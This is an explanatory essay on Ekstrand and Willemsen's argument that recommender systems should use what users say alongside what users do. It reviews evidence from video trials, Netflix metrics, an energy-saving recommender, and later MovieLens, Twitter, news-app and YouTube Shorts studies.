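# "Behaviorism is Not Enough": Ekstrand and Willemsen's Case for Recommenders That Listen to Users

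## How recommenders learn from behavior, and why a click is hard to interpret

A recommender system is software that picks or ranks items for a particular person, such as films on a streaming service, posts in a social feed, or products in a shop. Its designers have to decide what evidence of a person's taste to give it and how to tell whether it works. By the mid-2010s, most designers used records of what people do for both purposes. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, called this practice behaviorism and argued that recommenders should also use what people say. Their four-page position paper appeared at RecSys, the field's main conference.

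Michael Ekstrand came from the engineering side and had run experiments on how users perceive recommendation algorithms and choose between them. Martijn Willemsen started in electrical engineering, took a doctorate in the psychology of decisions, and moved into recommender research around 2009.

### From clicks to a ranked list

*Explaining the user experience of recommender systems* (Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues, 2012) describes a typical recommender as working in three steps. The system collects evidence of a person's preferences, predicts how much that person would appreciate each item in the catalog, and shows the items with the highest predictions. In many systems, the person's reactions then become new evidence, and the cycle repeats.

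A recommender can base its prediction on the items themselves, so someone who has watched three westerns gets a fourth. Collaborative filtering instead predicts a person's reaction to an item from the reactions of people with similar records, and it needs no description of the items. The invented example below shows a video site with four users and five videos, where a 1 marks a click.

| | Bread baking | Knife sharpening | Sourdough | Guitar basics | Songwriting |
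|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Chloe | 1 | | | 1 | |
| Dev | | | | 1 | 1 |

To choose a new video for Ana, the system first measures how similar each other user's record is to hers. One simple measure is the number of videos both people clicked, divided by the number that at least one of them clicked. Ben scores 2/3, Chloe 1/3 and Dev 0. The system then scores each video Ana has not clicked by adding up the scores of the people who did. Sourdough gets 2/3, guitar basics 1/3 and songwriting 0, so the system recommends sourdough.

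Suppose Ana opened the knife video by accident and closed it after five seconds. The table still records a 1. Without that entry, Ben's score drops to 1/3, Chloe's rises to 1/2, and guitar basics ranks first. The blank cells are also ambiguous, because Dev may dislike bread or may not know the bread video exists.

Real systems have far more data and stronger methods. Matrix factorization, for instance, represents each user and each item as a short list of numbers, fitted so that combining the two lists reproduces the known entries of the table and fills in the missing ones. More data averages out random accidents like Ana's, but it doesn't correct errors that all run in the same direction. If a misleading thumbnail draws clicks from everybody, averaging over a million users doesn't remove the error.

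### Watching people and asking them

The table above consists of implicit feedback, or behavioral data, which a site logs in the background as people use it. *An Online Evaluation of Explicit Feedback Mechanisms for Recommender Systems* (Dooms, De Pessemier and Martens, 2011) defines explicit feedback as feedback that requires the user to take an active part. Star ratings are the familiar example, but a person can also criticize a suggestion, say which features of a product matter most, answer a survey or state a goal.

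The two kinds of data roughly match a distinction from economics. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices, and a stated preference is one that the person reports when asked. Inferring a preference from a click assumes that the person knew what the item was, had decent alternatives and picked what they wanted. Inferring one from an answer assumes that the person understood the question, knew what they preferred and replied honestly.

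Willemsen's doctoral research gives reason to doubt that one of these methods yields the true value and the other a noisy copy. In a 2024 interview on the podcast Recsperts, Willemsen described several ways to find out which of two options a person prefers. A researcher can ask the person to choose, to score each option on a scale, or to say how option B would have to change to become as attractive as option A. The results differ, and changing the question can reverse which option ranks higher, an effect psychologists call preference reversal. So when people say one thing and do another, the mismatch alone does not show which to believe.

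### Why the field moved from ratings to behavior

Early recommenders relied mostly on ratings. Researchers tested them by hiding some of the ratings, having the algorithm predict them, and measuring the error. Willemsen sees the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve the accuracy of the company's predictions by 10 percent, as typical of that period.

McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006) argued in *Being accurate is not enough* that the most accurate recommendations by the standard metrics are sometimes not the most useful ones, and that the narrow focus on accuracy had harmed the field. For example, a system that suggests the next episode of a series someone already follows will be right nearly every time but will save that person almost no effort. In the preface to a 2012 workshop, Amatriain, Castells and colleagues observed that rating error was still by far the dominant offline test, although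 the community generally agreed that it was not enough. They pointed out that people receive a list and never see the predicted ratings that produced it.

Behavior looked like a strong alternative to ratings because the data are plentiful. People produce them simply by using a service, whereas every rating takes a moment's effort. That difference grows with time. In a 20-day trial of a video site, Knijnenburg and colleagues found that participants gave fewer ratings in later sessions, while their clicks and viewing time went up.

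Past behavior also predicts future behavior very well, as Ekstrand and Willemsen grant. They quote Xavier Amatriain, who drew on experience at Netflix and elsewhere, as saying that implicit signals "almost always" do better than explicit ones. They accept that this is true for many applications, particularly in media and online shopping.

Companies can also tie behavior to revenue more directly than they can answers to a satisfaction survey. In an A/B test, a company gives random groups of users different versions of its system and compares what they do. Because the groups are random, the company can attribute a large enough difference between them to the version. If it compares purchases, it can estimate how much a change of algorithm is worth in sales.

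Some behavior is never logged. Dooms and colleagues, who were working on event recommendations, could not monitor whether a user had attended an event. But on a streaming service or in a web shop, where users choose and often consume items on the same screen, there were good reasons to prefer behavior to ratings.

Willemsen confirmed on Recsperts that the 2016 paper's title refers to that of the paper by McNee and colleagues. The reference fits because the earlier paper criticized a measure that no longer reflected what users need, and Ekstrand and Willemsen made the same complaint about the measure that replaced it. An A/B test can show that a new version caused more clicks, but not what those clicks meant.

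### When fewer clicks were a good sign

Willemsen's favorite example comes from a European research project called MyMedia, in which the team compared real recommendations with random ones on a video site. Willemsen said in the interview that people who got real recommendations clicked less and spent less time on the system, so the researchers worried that it was failing. Yet the questionnaires showed that these people liked their recommendations more. They clicked less because they found something relevant, watched it to the end and left, while people with random recommendations clicked around looking for something tolerable to watch.

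Knijnenburg and colleagues report that the participants were 43 volunteers, colleagues and partners of the European Microsoft Innovation Center, with an average age of 31. They used a modified version of MSN Clipclub, a site for short video clips, with the recommendations in a highlighted section. Eighteen were randomly assigned to personalized recommendations, which an algorithm matched to their preferences, and 25 to random clips. Both groups were told that rating clips would change the recommendations, though in the random group rating only produced a new random batch. A rating request that participants could dismiss popped up every five minutes.

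After half an hour, everyone filled in questionnaires on the quality of the recommendations, their satisfaction with the clips they had chosen, and how effective they found the system. The researchers then compared the answers with the click logs.

Participants rated personalized recommendations higher in quality, and those who perceived higher quality were more satisfied and had a better opinion of the system. The personalized group also watched more clips in full, about 15 on average against 10. But across all participants, those who thought the system more effective had clicked on fewer clips and spent less total time viewing. The correlations were moderate, between −0.34 and −0.41. Knijnenburg and colleagues had expected the opposite. They concluded that these participants had needed to browse less, which is the purpose of recommendations. Total viewing time was therefore misleading in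 the same way as clicks, even though it might seem a safer measure.

The published result is slightly narrower than the story in the interview. The article reports that the two groups differed in clips watched to the end. For clicks and viewing time, it reports a correlation with people's opinion of the system but does not directly compare the groups. The data may well have shown fewer clicks with real recommendations than with random ones, as the interview describes, but the article does not report this.

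The study was also small and lasted only half an hour, its participants were close to the company that hosted it, and the authors call the comparison with random clips a bit unbalanced. On its own, it would only weakly support a general claim about clicks.

A larger trial, in which 108 people in Germany used the same site over 20 days, strengthens this finding. The researchers compared two personalized algorithms with a plain list of the most popular clips. People who were more satisfied with their choices again clicked on fewer clips and watched more of them to the end, and people who thought the recommendations were good ran fewer searches. However, the team discarded every questionnaire from a session with fewer than 12 clicks, 172 of the 430 in total, because they took so few clicks to mean insignificant use. The rule is understandable, but some of those sessions may have belonged to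 people who found what they wanted at once, and the researchers themselves warn against interpreting a low click count this way.

Watching clips to the end is also an imperfect sign of satisfaction. In the same trial, one of the personalized algorithms slightly raised people's satisfaction with their choices, though the effect fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Yet it lowered the share of clips they finished once the analysis took satisfaction into account. Completion was still a better sign of satisfaction than clicks on this site, but nobody could have known that from the logs without the questionnaires.

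Even within one feature, the behavior that indicates success can differ between users. Willemsen gave the example of Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalized playlist of new music, whose usage data the company had trouble interpreting. Some listeners let the playlist run for hours while they worked. Others heard one song they liked, went to the album and did not come back. Judged by time spent on it, the playlist seems to have failed the second group, even though those listeners found the new music they came for. According to Willemsen, Spotify's researchers needed surveys and interviews to discover four or five such patterns, each of which looked different in the data.

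All this concerns the use of clicks to judge whether a recommender succeeds. In the same research, clicks worked well as data for making predictions. In the German trial, the algorithm that learned from all of a user's clicks was the most successful of the three, and people rated its recommendations above the popular clips. The algorithm that learned from ratings brought no such gain in perceived quality. The two algorithms differed in more than their input, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of using clicks, but Knijnenburg and colleagues suggest that clicks may have had an advantage because they accumulated faster.

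Working with the BBC, they ran a closer comparison in which 58 British participants used a television recommender that switched every three days between a list of the most popular programs, matrix factorization trained on clicks, and matrix factorization trained on ratings. Both personalized versions beat the popular list by about the same margin, but for different reasons. Participants saw more variety in the ratings-based recommendations, which made them think better of them overall. The click-based version raised perceived quality directly, without adding variety.

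Knijnenburg and colleagues suspect a pigeonholing effect, in which an algorithm that learns from clicks recommends more of what a person has clicked, most of the person's next clicks fall on those recommendations, and the range of items narrows with each round. A low rating can interrupt this loop because it records that the person tried an item and did not want more, which a click log does not record.

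## What the paper argues, and where it would let users speak

The trials on the video site showed how easily a designer can misread clicks. Ekstrand and Willemsen argue more broadly that a person may enjoy what a system recommends and still have goals it does not serve, so designers should ask about those goals. This would matter even if clicks measured enjoyment perfectly. They accept the use of behavioral data, which they say "rightly plays a significant role in recommendation", but object to ignoring what users say whenever it disagrees with what users do.

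### Every metric contains a value judgment

A company that picks the algorithm with the most clicks has decided that a good recommendation is one people click. It may have good reasons, but that decision does not come from the data. Ekstrand and Willemsen say the same of choosing algorithms by sales or by engagement, the amount of measurable activity on a platform. Since every design reflects somebody's values, they ask whose values a design reflects and whether designers state them openly enough for others to dispute them.

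Ekstrand and Willemsen draw here on Ursula Franklin, a physicist who wrote about technology and society and used the word "reciprocity" for the give-and-take of a face-to-face conversation between equals. Without reciprocity, users can only accept or reject what they get. Someone who dislikes all ten videos on a page can skip them, but the company can't learn from the skips that this person would rather have a weekly list, or no list at all. Ekstrand and Willemsen also cite the anthropologist Lucy Suchman in support of participatory design, which involves the people who will use a system in deciding its purpose and form. Suchman argues that this makes the values in a design explicit.

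The paper's argument for listening to users is partly about respect, so good sales figures don't refute it. But asking users doesn't settle whose values should take priority. Users disagree with each other and with the company, and Ekstrand and Willemsen say only that designers must balance user input with their own vision for the product.

### Value or addiction

The practical case starts with a remark by Neil Hunt, then Netflix's chief product officer, in a keynote at RecSys 2014. According to Ekstrand and Willemsen, Hunt said that Netflix's key metric, users watching movies, could not distinguish people who got value from the service from people addicted to it. The abstract that ACM RecSys published for the keynote does not include the remark, but it does include the question of what makes a recommendation valuable, with examples such as finding hidden gems or spending less time browsing.

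A year later, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, explained why the company nonetheless relied on behavior. All its revenue came from subscriptions that members could easily cancel, so Gomez-Uribe and Hunt considered maximizing revenue "fairly equivalent" to maximizing the value members received. That made retention, the share of members who keep subscribing, the natural measure of success. But retention was already high and hardly changed. If half the members in a test stay, detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes about two million people in each group. Netflix therefore also compared viewing time, because improvements in it were strongly correlated with improvements in retention.

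Hunt's problem arises at this step. Someone who watches for three hours and enjoys it adds the same amount to the total as someone who watches for three hours and wishes they had gone to bed, and both may keep paying.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also give a reason to distrust what customers say. Netflix's customers asked for as much choice as possible and comprehensive search tools, but a few compelling choices, simply presented, worked better. This is good evidence that people design menus poorly, but weaker evidence that they misjudge their own interests, because Netflix judged what worked mainly by viewing and retention.

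The other practical problem is that a system trained on past behavior tends to reinforce it. On Recsperts, Willemsen gave the example of someone who eats a lot of hamburgers but wants to live more healthily. An ordinary recommender will suggest more hamburgers. Ekstrand and Willemsen list other cases, such as developing a new taste in music, picking the most important task from a to-do list, and escaping a social feed full of posts that people read only to get angry. In each case the person wants to act differently than they have in the past, so predicting their next action more accurately does not help them.

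### Four points where users could have a say

Users could contribute while designers are still deciding what a recommender is for. When Twitter replaced its reverse-chronological timeline with one filtered by an algorithm, a number of vocal users were angry. A common complaint was that Twitter did not understand how people used the service or what problems they had with it. Ekstrand and Willemsen ask whether users would have received the change better if they had felt heard. They don't know the answer, and vocal users may not represent the rest, but the complaint concerned the purpose of the timeline, which Twitter could have discussed with users before building anything. Ekstrand and Willemsen call users' expressed desires a "third leg" of design, beside expert judgment and behavioral data. They also welcome A/B tests as a check on designers' hunches.

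Once a system exists, users could choose which algorithm makes their recommendations. MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, already let people adjust their recommendations, and Ekstrand and Willemsen imagine users mixing several methods to get the kind of list they want that day. A company could instead build software that predicts which algorithm suits the occasion. The two approaches are compatible, since users' choices would provide data for developing and testing the automatic version.

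People could also give input while the recommender is running. The developers of Buzzr, a news recommender, compared several ways of selecting articles and found that using a person's explicit subscriptions gave more useful recommendations than drawing on a broader pool of feeds. Ekstrand and Willemsen suggest a simpler kind of input for Facebook and Twitter, a "must read" flag for friends whose every post a user wants to see. An algorithm would struggle to infer that preference from clicks if the friend posts twice a year.

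Ekstrand and Willemsen propose using the transtheoretical model from psychology to help people who want to change a habit. The model divides change into five stages: not yet considering it, considering it, preparing, acting and maintaining the new behavior. A recommender could raise awareness among people not yet considering a change and offer a personal plan to those preparing for one. For people maintaining a new behavior, it should avoid suggestions that might cause a relapse. Two people with the same history could therefore need quite different recommendations if they are at different stages.

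Finally, designers could ask users how well the system works, which would help them interpret an A/B test. In the Recsperts interview, Willemsen described a new algorithm that serves people's goals better but gives them less variety. If people care about both, the gain and the loss can cancel out, and the company sees no difference and may abandon a good idea. Asking one or two hundred people about goals and variety could reveal what happened. Ekstrand and Willemsen similarly recommend asking people whether they perceive the diversity that designers think they have added. They warn that designers learn little from a badly planned or undersized user study, but they find it easier to understand people's reasons from a survey than from behavior alone.

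Willemsen added that once a study has shown which behavior goes with satisfaction, a company can track that behavior instead of having to keep asking users.

### When words and deeds differ

Conflicts between what people say and what they do are harder to handle. Suppose a subscriber says they want to watch documentaries but watches crime shows every night. Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possibilities. The subscriber may not understand their own desires, in which case the system should ignore what they say and follow their behavior. Or the subscriber may be unhappy with their behavior and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on it will reinforce the habit.

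The paper offers no test for telling these apart. The viewing log and the subscriber's answer are the same in both cases. A designer could also ask whether the subscriber is satisfied with how they spend their evenings, and Ekstrand and Willemsen do want to know whether users are satisfied with their choices in the short and long term. But people who misjudge their desires may also misjudge their regrets, so a designer who trusts behavior over words can dismiss the second answer for the same reason as the first.

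Some kinds of behavior could help show what users want. A commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, described trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led the commenter to spend more time on the site than they wanted. Trying to restrict one's own viewing is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction than saying in a survey that one likes documentaries. A company could also put documentaries at the top of a subscriber's page for a month, then ask whether they liked the change. If they watched the documentaries and were glad they had, their earlier viewing log was a poor guide to what they wanted.

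Other explanations are possible too. The service may have few good documentaries, and Ekstrand and Willemsen note earlier in the paper that a lack of meaningful alternatives can drive behavior. The subscriber may be lost, like the people who clicked around random clips on the video site. They may also have said "documentaries" because it sounded respectable. Or both preferences may be real but belong to different occasions. Willemsen observed on Recsperts that an evening of Netflix with friends and beer has a different goal from one with a spouse and a good bottle of wine.

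Depending on the explanation, the remedy may be a wider catalog, a clearer page, or a question less likely to draw a flattering answer. Neither of the paper's two rules covers these cases. The argument establishes only that a system that always follows behavior over stated preferences will fail people who want to change their behavior. The paper does not try to measure how many people that is, or on which services.

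### Choosing the next step: an energy example

Saving energy at home is the paper's most developed example of a recommender built around a goal. Starke, Willemsen and Snijders, in *Saving energy in 1-D* (2015), used the Rasch model, a tool from psychological testing that places people and tasks on a single scale. Oonk, Starke and Willemsen (2025), in *Goal setting and signposting in a rasch-based recommender system*, set out how it works. A measure counts as difficult if few people take it, and a person counts as able if they already take many. The probability P that a person with ability a takes a measure of difficulty d is

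P = exp(a − d) / (1 + exp(a − d))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. The table applies the formula to someone with an ability of 1, using invented difficulties.

| Measure | Difficulty (d) | a − d | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off the lights | −1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Buying an efficient washing machine | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Installing solar panels | 3 | −2 | 0.12 |

A system that recommends the most probable behavior suggests turning off the lights. Its prediction will usually be right, but the advice is useless to someone who very likely does this already. A system designed to help people progress suggests something about as difficult as the washing machine step, which is new to many people at this level but still within reach. If the person takes several such steps and their estimated ability rises to 2, the probability for solar panels increases from 0.12 to 0.27,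 and harder advice starts to make sense.

This system uses a person's behavior to work out where they stand now, and their goal to decide which direction its recommendations should take. The designer adds a preference for harder measures, which isn't in the formula, because the person wants to save more energy.

Willemsen relies on what people say for little else here. As he pointed out on Recsperts, most people will say yes when asked if they want to save energy, so it may be better to look at what they do. According to Oonk and colleagues, the theory behind the model goes further and treats attitude and behavior as two aspects of the same thing, so that a person's attitude shows in the difficult steps they are willing to take. On that view, somebody who professes great concern and does very little has a weak attitude, and there is no conflict between words and deeds to explain. This is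 in tension with the paper, in which Ekstrand and Willemsen ask designers to take such conflicts seriously.

The evidence for the approach is mixed. In an online experiment with 196 users, Starke and colleagues found that people preferred measures that fit their Rasch profile to measures that fit their attitude to conservation. Later work, which Oonk and colleagues review, found that users also liked the tailored system better than one without personalization. But the tailored advice did not lead them to choose larger savings overall.

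Oonk and colleagues suspected that users had lacked a definite goal, so they ran an experiment with 202 participants in which some could choose an easy, moderate or difficult savings target. Participants selected measures worth 316 kilowatt-hours a year, but having a target made no measurable difference to the savings or to their experience of the system. One experiment with one kind of target does not refute the general idea, but the 2016 paper does recommend asking users for their goals, as this experiment did.

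### Can people say what they want, and will they?

Willemsen accepts that asking does not always produce a good answer. Preference reversals occur even with two simple options. Goals are harder still, Willemsen said on Recsperts, because many are latent, meaning that people are not fully aware of them. His solution is to ask in context, by involving people in the design so they can see what they are helping to make. People often discover what they want to watch by looking at a few suggestions, and may discover their goals similarly.

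This helps with vague answers, since reacting to a prototype is easier than describing an ideal system from nothing. It helps less with reversals, because a prototype is one way of asking the question, and a different one might bring out a different goal. Designers could try several prototypes and give more weight to goals that keep coming up. But they would still hear from only a few people, and Ekstrand and Willemsen leave open how participatory design could work at the scale of the largest internet services.

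People may also not bother to answer. Commenting on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, TedSanders, who worked on Netflix's recommender, wrote that only a small fraction of its users gave star or thumb ratings. The commenter argued that any one app takes up a tiny part of a person's day, and that controls often fail because nobody uses them.

How much this objection matters depends on where users have their say. For design and evaluation, a company needs only a sample of users, and it can pay them to take part. The objection is stronger against letting users choose algorithms or set personal goals, because a company can't learn what one subscriber wants by surveying others. A control like the "must read" flag has the best chance of succeeding there, since a user taps it once and it stays in effect for years.

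TedSanders also asked whether people's true preference would be to have no subscription if following their stated preferences made more of them unsubscribe. The commenter thought the answer unclear, and it is, again because you can't tell from a count of cancellations why people left. Some might leave because the documentaries they asked for bored them. Others might have wanted to watch less all along and, once they did, found the service no longer worth the fee.

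The commenter defended Netflix by arguing that it earns money from subscriptions rather than viewing, so its interests differ from its members' only if people spend money on things they do not want. Hunt's addicted viewer may be such a person.

Another participant in the thread worried about the opposite mistake. If a system follows people's considered judgments, they may cut out all their "unvirtuous fun" and then stop using a service they had liked. This worry fairly applies to Ekstrand and Willemsen's hope that recommenders will support users' "better selves". Ekstrand and Willemsen let users define their better selves, but people setting goals may forget how much they value an idle evening.

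In one of Vendrov and Nixon's proposals, users would see once a month how they had divided their time among politics, sports, entertainment and educational content, and could set the division they prefer. A subscriber could then ask for more documentaries and still keep an hour of crime shows.

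## How recommender research received the paper, and what later studies found

Ekstrand and Willemsen left their proposals for others to test. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 71 works citing their paper as of May 2026. The count doesn't measure whether anyone took the paper's advice, and authors have cited it for different parts of its argument. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) cite it for its account of the usual assumption that people want to see whatever they engage with. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) credit it with anticipating the idea that people's expectations contain information missing from their behavior and past ratings.

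Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, cite it for the complaint that users have no reciprocity with designers, and they think little has changed since. In the field's research, they write, "behavior is treated as truth". Researchers often train a model to predict a person's next click, for example, which rewards it for repeating the past. They also report that reviewers have objected to their studies of users for not improving an algorithm. They contrast current practice with what they would prefer:

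| | Status quo | Better alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about preferences | Stable | Noisy and dependent on context |
| Evaluation | Standard accuracy metrics | Human goals, studied with several methods |
| Goal of the system | Maximize clicks or accuracy | Support reflection, fairness and trust |
| Testing a model | One-off benchmarks | Transparent, repeatable tests in context |
| Role of the user | Target of optimization | Stakeholder and co-designer |

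Ekstrand co-wrote both papers, so this verdict is not independent, but it has some outside support. A review of research on recommender evaluation from 2017 to 2022, which Said and colleagues cite, found that 32 percent of the papers used a single metric and that most work relied heavily on stored data. A few researchers have started to measure how useful people's answers are.

### Predicting one's own ratings

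Asking people what they will like is useful only if they know, and psychologists have found reasons to doubt that they do. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, people predicted their enjoyment of an event better from a stranger's reaction to it than from information about the event itself. Collaborative filtering likewise uses other people's reactions to predict what someone will like.

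Chen and colleagues tested this with data from MovieLens. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the site's homepage showed members a film and asked whether they had seen it. Members who had not could say how many stars they expected to give it and how sure they were. The researchers collected 26,020 guesses and kept those where the member rated the film at least a day later. They required the gap because many earlier ratings came within half an hour of the guess, too soon to have watched the film. This left 551 guesses by 277 members.

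They compared these guesses with MovieLens's own predictions and with models they trained on up to 33 million ratings. These models included a matrix factorization model and an item-neighborhood model, which predicted a rating from the member's ratings of similar films. A combined model used all these predictions along with facts such as the film's age and genres.

| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs in the right order |
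|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Item neighborhood | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

The last column concerns pairs of films that the same member later rated differently, and a coin flip would get half of them right.

Members might have done well simply because they knew which films were generally popular, or how generous they themselves were with stars. To check this, Chen and colleagues treated a rating as the sum of four parts:

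rating = the film's general appeal + the member's generosity + the match between them + noise

Average ratings give an estimate of the first two parts. After the researchers subtracted that estimate from both the forecasts and the later ratings, what remained of members' guesses still correlated at 0.63 with what remained of the ratings, compared with at most 0.47 for the models' predictions. So members knew something about how well a particular film suited them that the models had not learned from their past ratings. They may, for instance, have seen a trailer they disliked or heard about the film from a friend whose taste they trust.

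Adding the member's guess to the combined model cut its squared error by 26 percent. Members' earlier guesses about other films did not detectably improve the model, even when the researchers gave more weight to guesses about similar films. This is a problem for a company that hopes to ask its users a few questions when they join and reuse the answers. How sure members felt also added little.

The result is less clear for ranking one person's films, which is much of what a recommender does. The trained models were 5 to 8 percentage points behind the members. That gap could be due to chance, but only 77 members had rated at least two films differently, so the study may have been too small to detect a real advantage. Members clearly beat MovieLens's own recommender, but that was a weak test, since ranking films by their average rating put 62 percent of pairs in the right order.

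The trained models did better when they had plenty of data. Members sometimes said they had not seen a film that they had rated, typically about four years earlier. Most of these were older films with thousands of ratings, and the models predicted the old ratings slightly better than the members did. The members' predictions still had a correlation of 0.67 with the old ratings. Since those ratings came first, this answers the possible objection that the main result came from members rating films to be consistent with their predictions. However, some members may have half remembered the film, which would have helped them.

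The study shows that asking people about a film beforehand adds to what they have already said about other films. It doesn't show how asking compares with watching people's clicks, because the models learned from and predicted ratings, which are also explicit feedback.

The data also have a selection problem. Members later rated only about 2 percent of the films they had made guesses about, mostly ones they expected to enjoy. They rated 10.2 percent of the films for which they had predicted five stars, but only 0.6 percent of those for which they had predicted one. If a member wrongly expects to hate a film that the machine correctly recommends, the member probably never watches it, so the member's mistake never enters the data. But if the machine wrongly predicts a low rating for a film the member is looking forward to, the member watches it and the machine's mistake counts. The bias can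 also favor the machine, because members ignore some of its bad recommendations, which also go unrecorded.

Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to rated films that resembled the unrated ones, for example in the member's guess and the film's popularity. The members' guesses still did better, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.53 for matrix factorization and 0.54 for the item-neighborhood model. But the correction assumes that, among otherwise similar cases, members are as likely to rate a film they disliked as one they liked. That would be false if people often switch off a dull film and never rate it. The researchers suggest a better test, in which people would predict how much they will enjoy films and then watch the ones they are assigned.

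Members ignored 98.8 percent of the three million prompts, which supports the objection that users won't bother to answer. But that is a share of prompts, not people, and about one in seven of the members who saw a prompt made at least one guess. MovieLens members are enthusiasts who rate films as a hobby, so a company's ordinary subscribers would probably answer less often.

### What people say about their own feeds

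Milli and colleagues compared what people say they want to see with what an algorithm that learns from behavior selects for them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, as a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then saw the tweets from both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like them. A journal version of the study followed in 2025.

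Overall, the two feeds did about equally well. Participants wanted 65 percent of the tweets the algorithm chose and 63 percent of those in the chronological feed, and they did not want about 13 percent in either. But they did not want 22 percent of the algorithm's political tweets, compared with 16 percent of those in the chronological feed. They also saw anger in 62 percent of the algorithm's political tweets, compared with 52 percent of those in the chronological feed.

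Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. A company that looked only at time spent would have chosen this feed and missed the problem with political tweets. A single survey question about the whole feed might not have revealed it either, since the overall shares were the same. The problem was limited, at about six extra unwanted tweets in every hundred political ones.

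Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the roughly twenty tweets each participant had judged and kept the ten that the participant most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger, less partisanship, and less hostility between political groups than the engagement-based one.

However, much of this improvement came from showing fewer tweets from the participant's political opponents. The simulated feed had less hostility toward the participant's own side, but about as much toward the opponents. Ranking by stated preference could therefore strengthen an echo chamber, in which people mostly see views they already hold. The simulation can't establish whether it would, because it had only twenty tweets to choose from, about half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. Participants might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if there had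 been more of them.

The researchers also tested a version in which, when a participant wanted several tweets equally, those without hostility toward a political group were chosen instead of a random selection. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the participant's own side. But the designers' values then decided part of the ranking, as Ekstrand and Willemsen would expect.

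In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) are more optimistic about echo chambers. They gave young American adults a minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. Each person then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers kept only people who had engaged with low-quality news but given it at most one coin, so the study can't show how common this gap is.

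In interviews, 20 of the selected participants each arranged 15 Facebook posts into a news feed for one of three fictional users, such as a young conservative. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. The participants put more trustworthy sources at the top. Their feeds also had a similar balance of left-leaning and right-leaning sources, so the researchers conclude that following stated preferences need not create echo chambers.

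This is weaker evidence than the Twitter audit on that point, because people may recommend a more balanced mix of content to others than they would choose for themselves. One participant placed Fox News and CNN side by side so that the fictional user would not get only one kind of content, but that participant might skip one of them in their own feed. The researchers had also deliberately included posts from both sides, whereas the Twitter participants judged tweets from their own feeds.

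Four participants produced something close to the engagement-based feed. Two did so on purpose, because they approached the task as a social media company would. The other two wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but did not know which news outlets were reliable. Letting users like these pick their own sources would not be enough. An option to sort by reliability, which other participants suggested, might help them more.

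### Interests on a profile and clicks on the news

Evidence from a mobile news app is less favorable to asking users what they want. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared the interests that 698 users had selected in their profiles with the articles they opened over six months. For 77 percent of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. Some of this agreement would occur by chance when users select several popular categories. When Park randomly swapped profiles between users, the figure was still 62 percent. With random interests drawn according to each category's popularity, it was 55 percent.

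Park also measured the overlap between each user's stated interests and their three most-clicked categories. The average was only 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the swapped profiles, on the same scale as Ana's similarity to other users, where 1 means identical lists. So stated interests predicted what people would open, but only weakly.

The average is low partly because of how overlap is measured. If a user selects eight interests and two of them are among their three most-clicked categories, the lists share two of nine distinct categories, which gives a score of 0.22. Even if all three were among the interests, the score would be only 0.375. Many users had also clicked on very few articles, and among users with at least ten clicks, the average rose to 0.31.

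The clicks are also an imperfect record of taste. About 65 percent came from headline sections of the app, where an important story may attract people with no special interest in its subject. The logs show that someone opened an article but not whether they read it. Because the app stored only the latest version of each profile, Park could not tell whether users chose their interests before or after opening the articles.

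A mismatch here could mean that people described their interests badly, or that the app drew them to articles they had not been looking for. The clicks can't show which explanation is right, and the same problem arises with the subscriber who asks for documentaries and watches crime shows. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a list of broad interests, and it is consistent with the MovieLens finding that answers about other films could not replace an answer about the film in question.

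### Asking while people scroll

A company that needs specific answers could ask for them when they matter. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built Compass, a browser extension that does this on YouTube Shorts. A user can ask to see more of a subject, such as scientific fun facts, or to avoid it. Compass turns the request into a short description of which videos count. When it can't determine whether a video fits, it asks the user during the video and adjusts the description.

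Compass also uses behavior to decide what to ask. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it may ask whether they want to avoid such clips. This is close to what Ekstrand and Willemsen wanted, since behavior prompts the question and the user answers it.

The Compass extension cannot directly control YouTube's algorithm, which learns from behavior. So when a requested subject becomes rare in the feed, the extension searches for matching videos and simulates watching and liking them in a background tab. If that doesn't work, it inserts videos directly into the feed. It also removes videos the user has asked to avoid.

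Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people over ten days. Eight used the full version. The other seven could state the same kinds of preferences on a separate page, but they got no questions in the feed and had to restart the adjustment themselves when their feed drifted. People with the full version refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, and the others 0.14 times. One person in the second group forgot the tool existed.

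In the full version, 49.3 percent of the videos matched something the user had asked to see more of, compared with 20.3 percent in the other group. These videos took up 58.7 percent of viewing time, compared with 21.0 percent in the other group. So users watched what they had asked for when the feed supplied it, which suggests that they had not asked merely to sound respectable.

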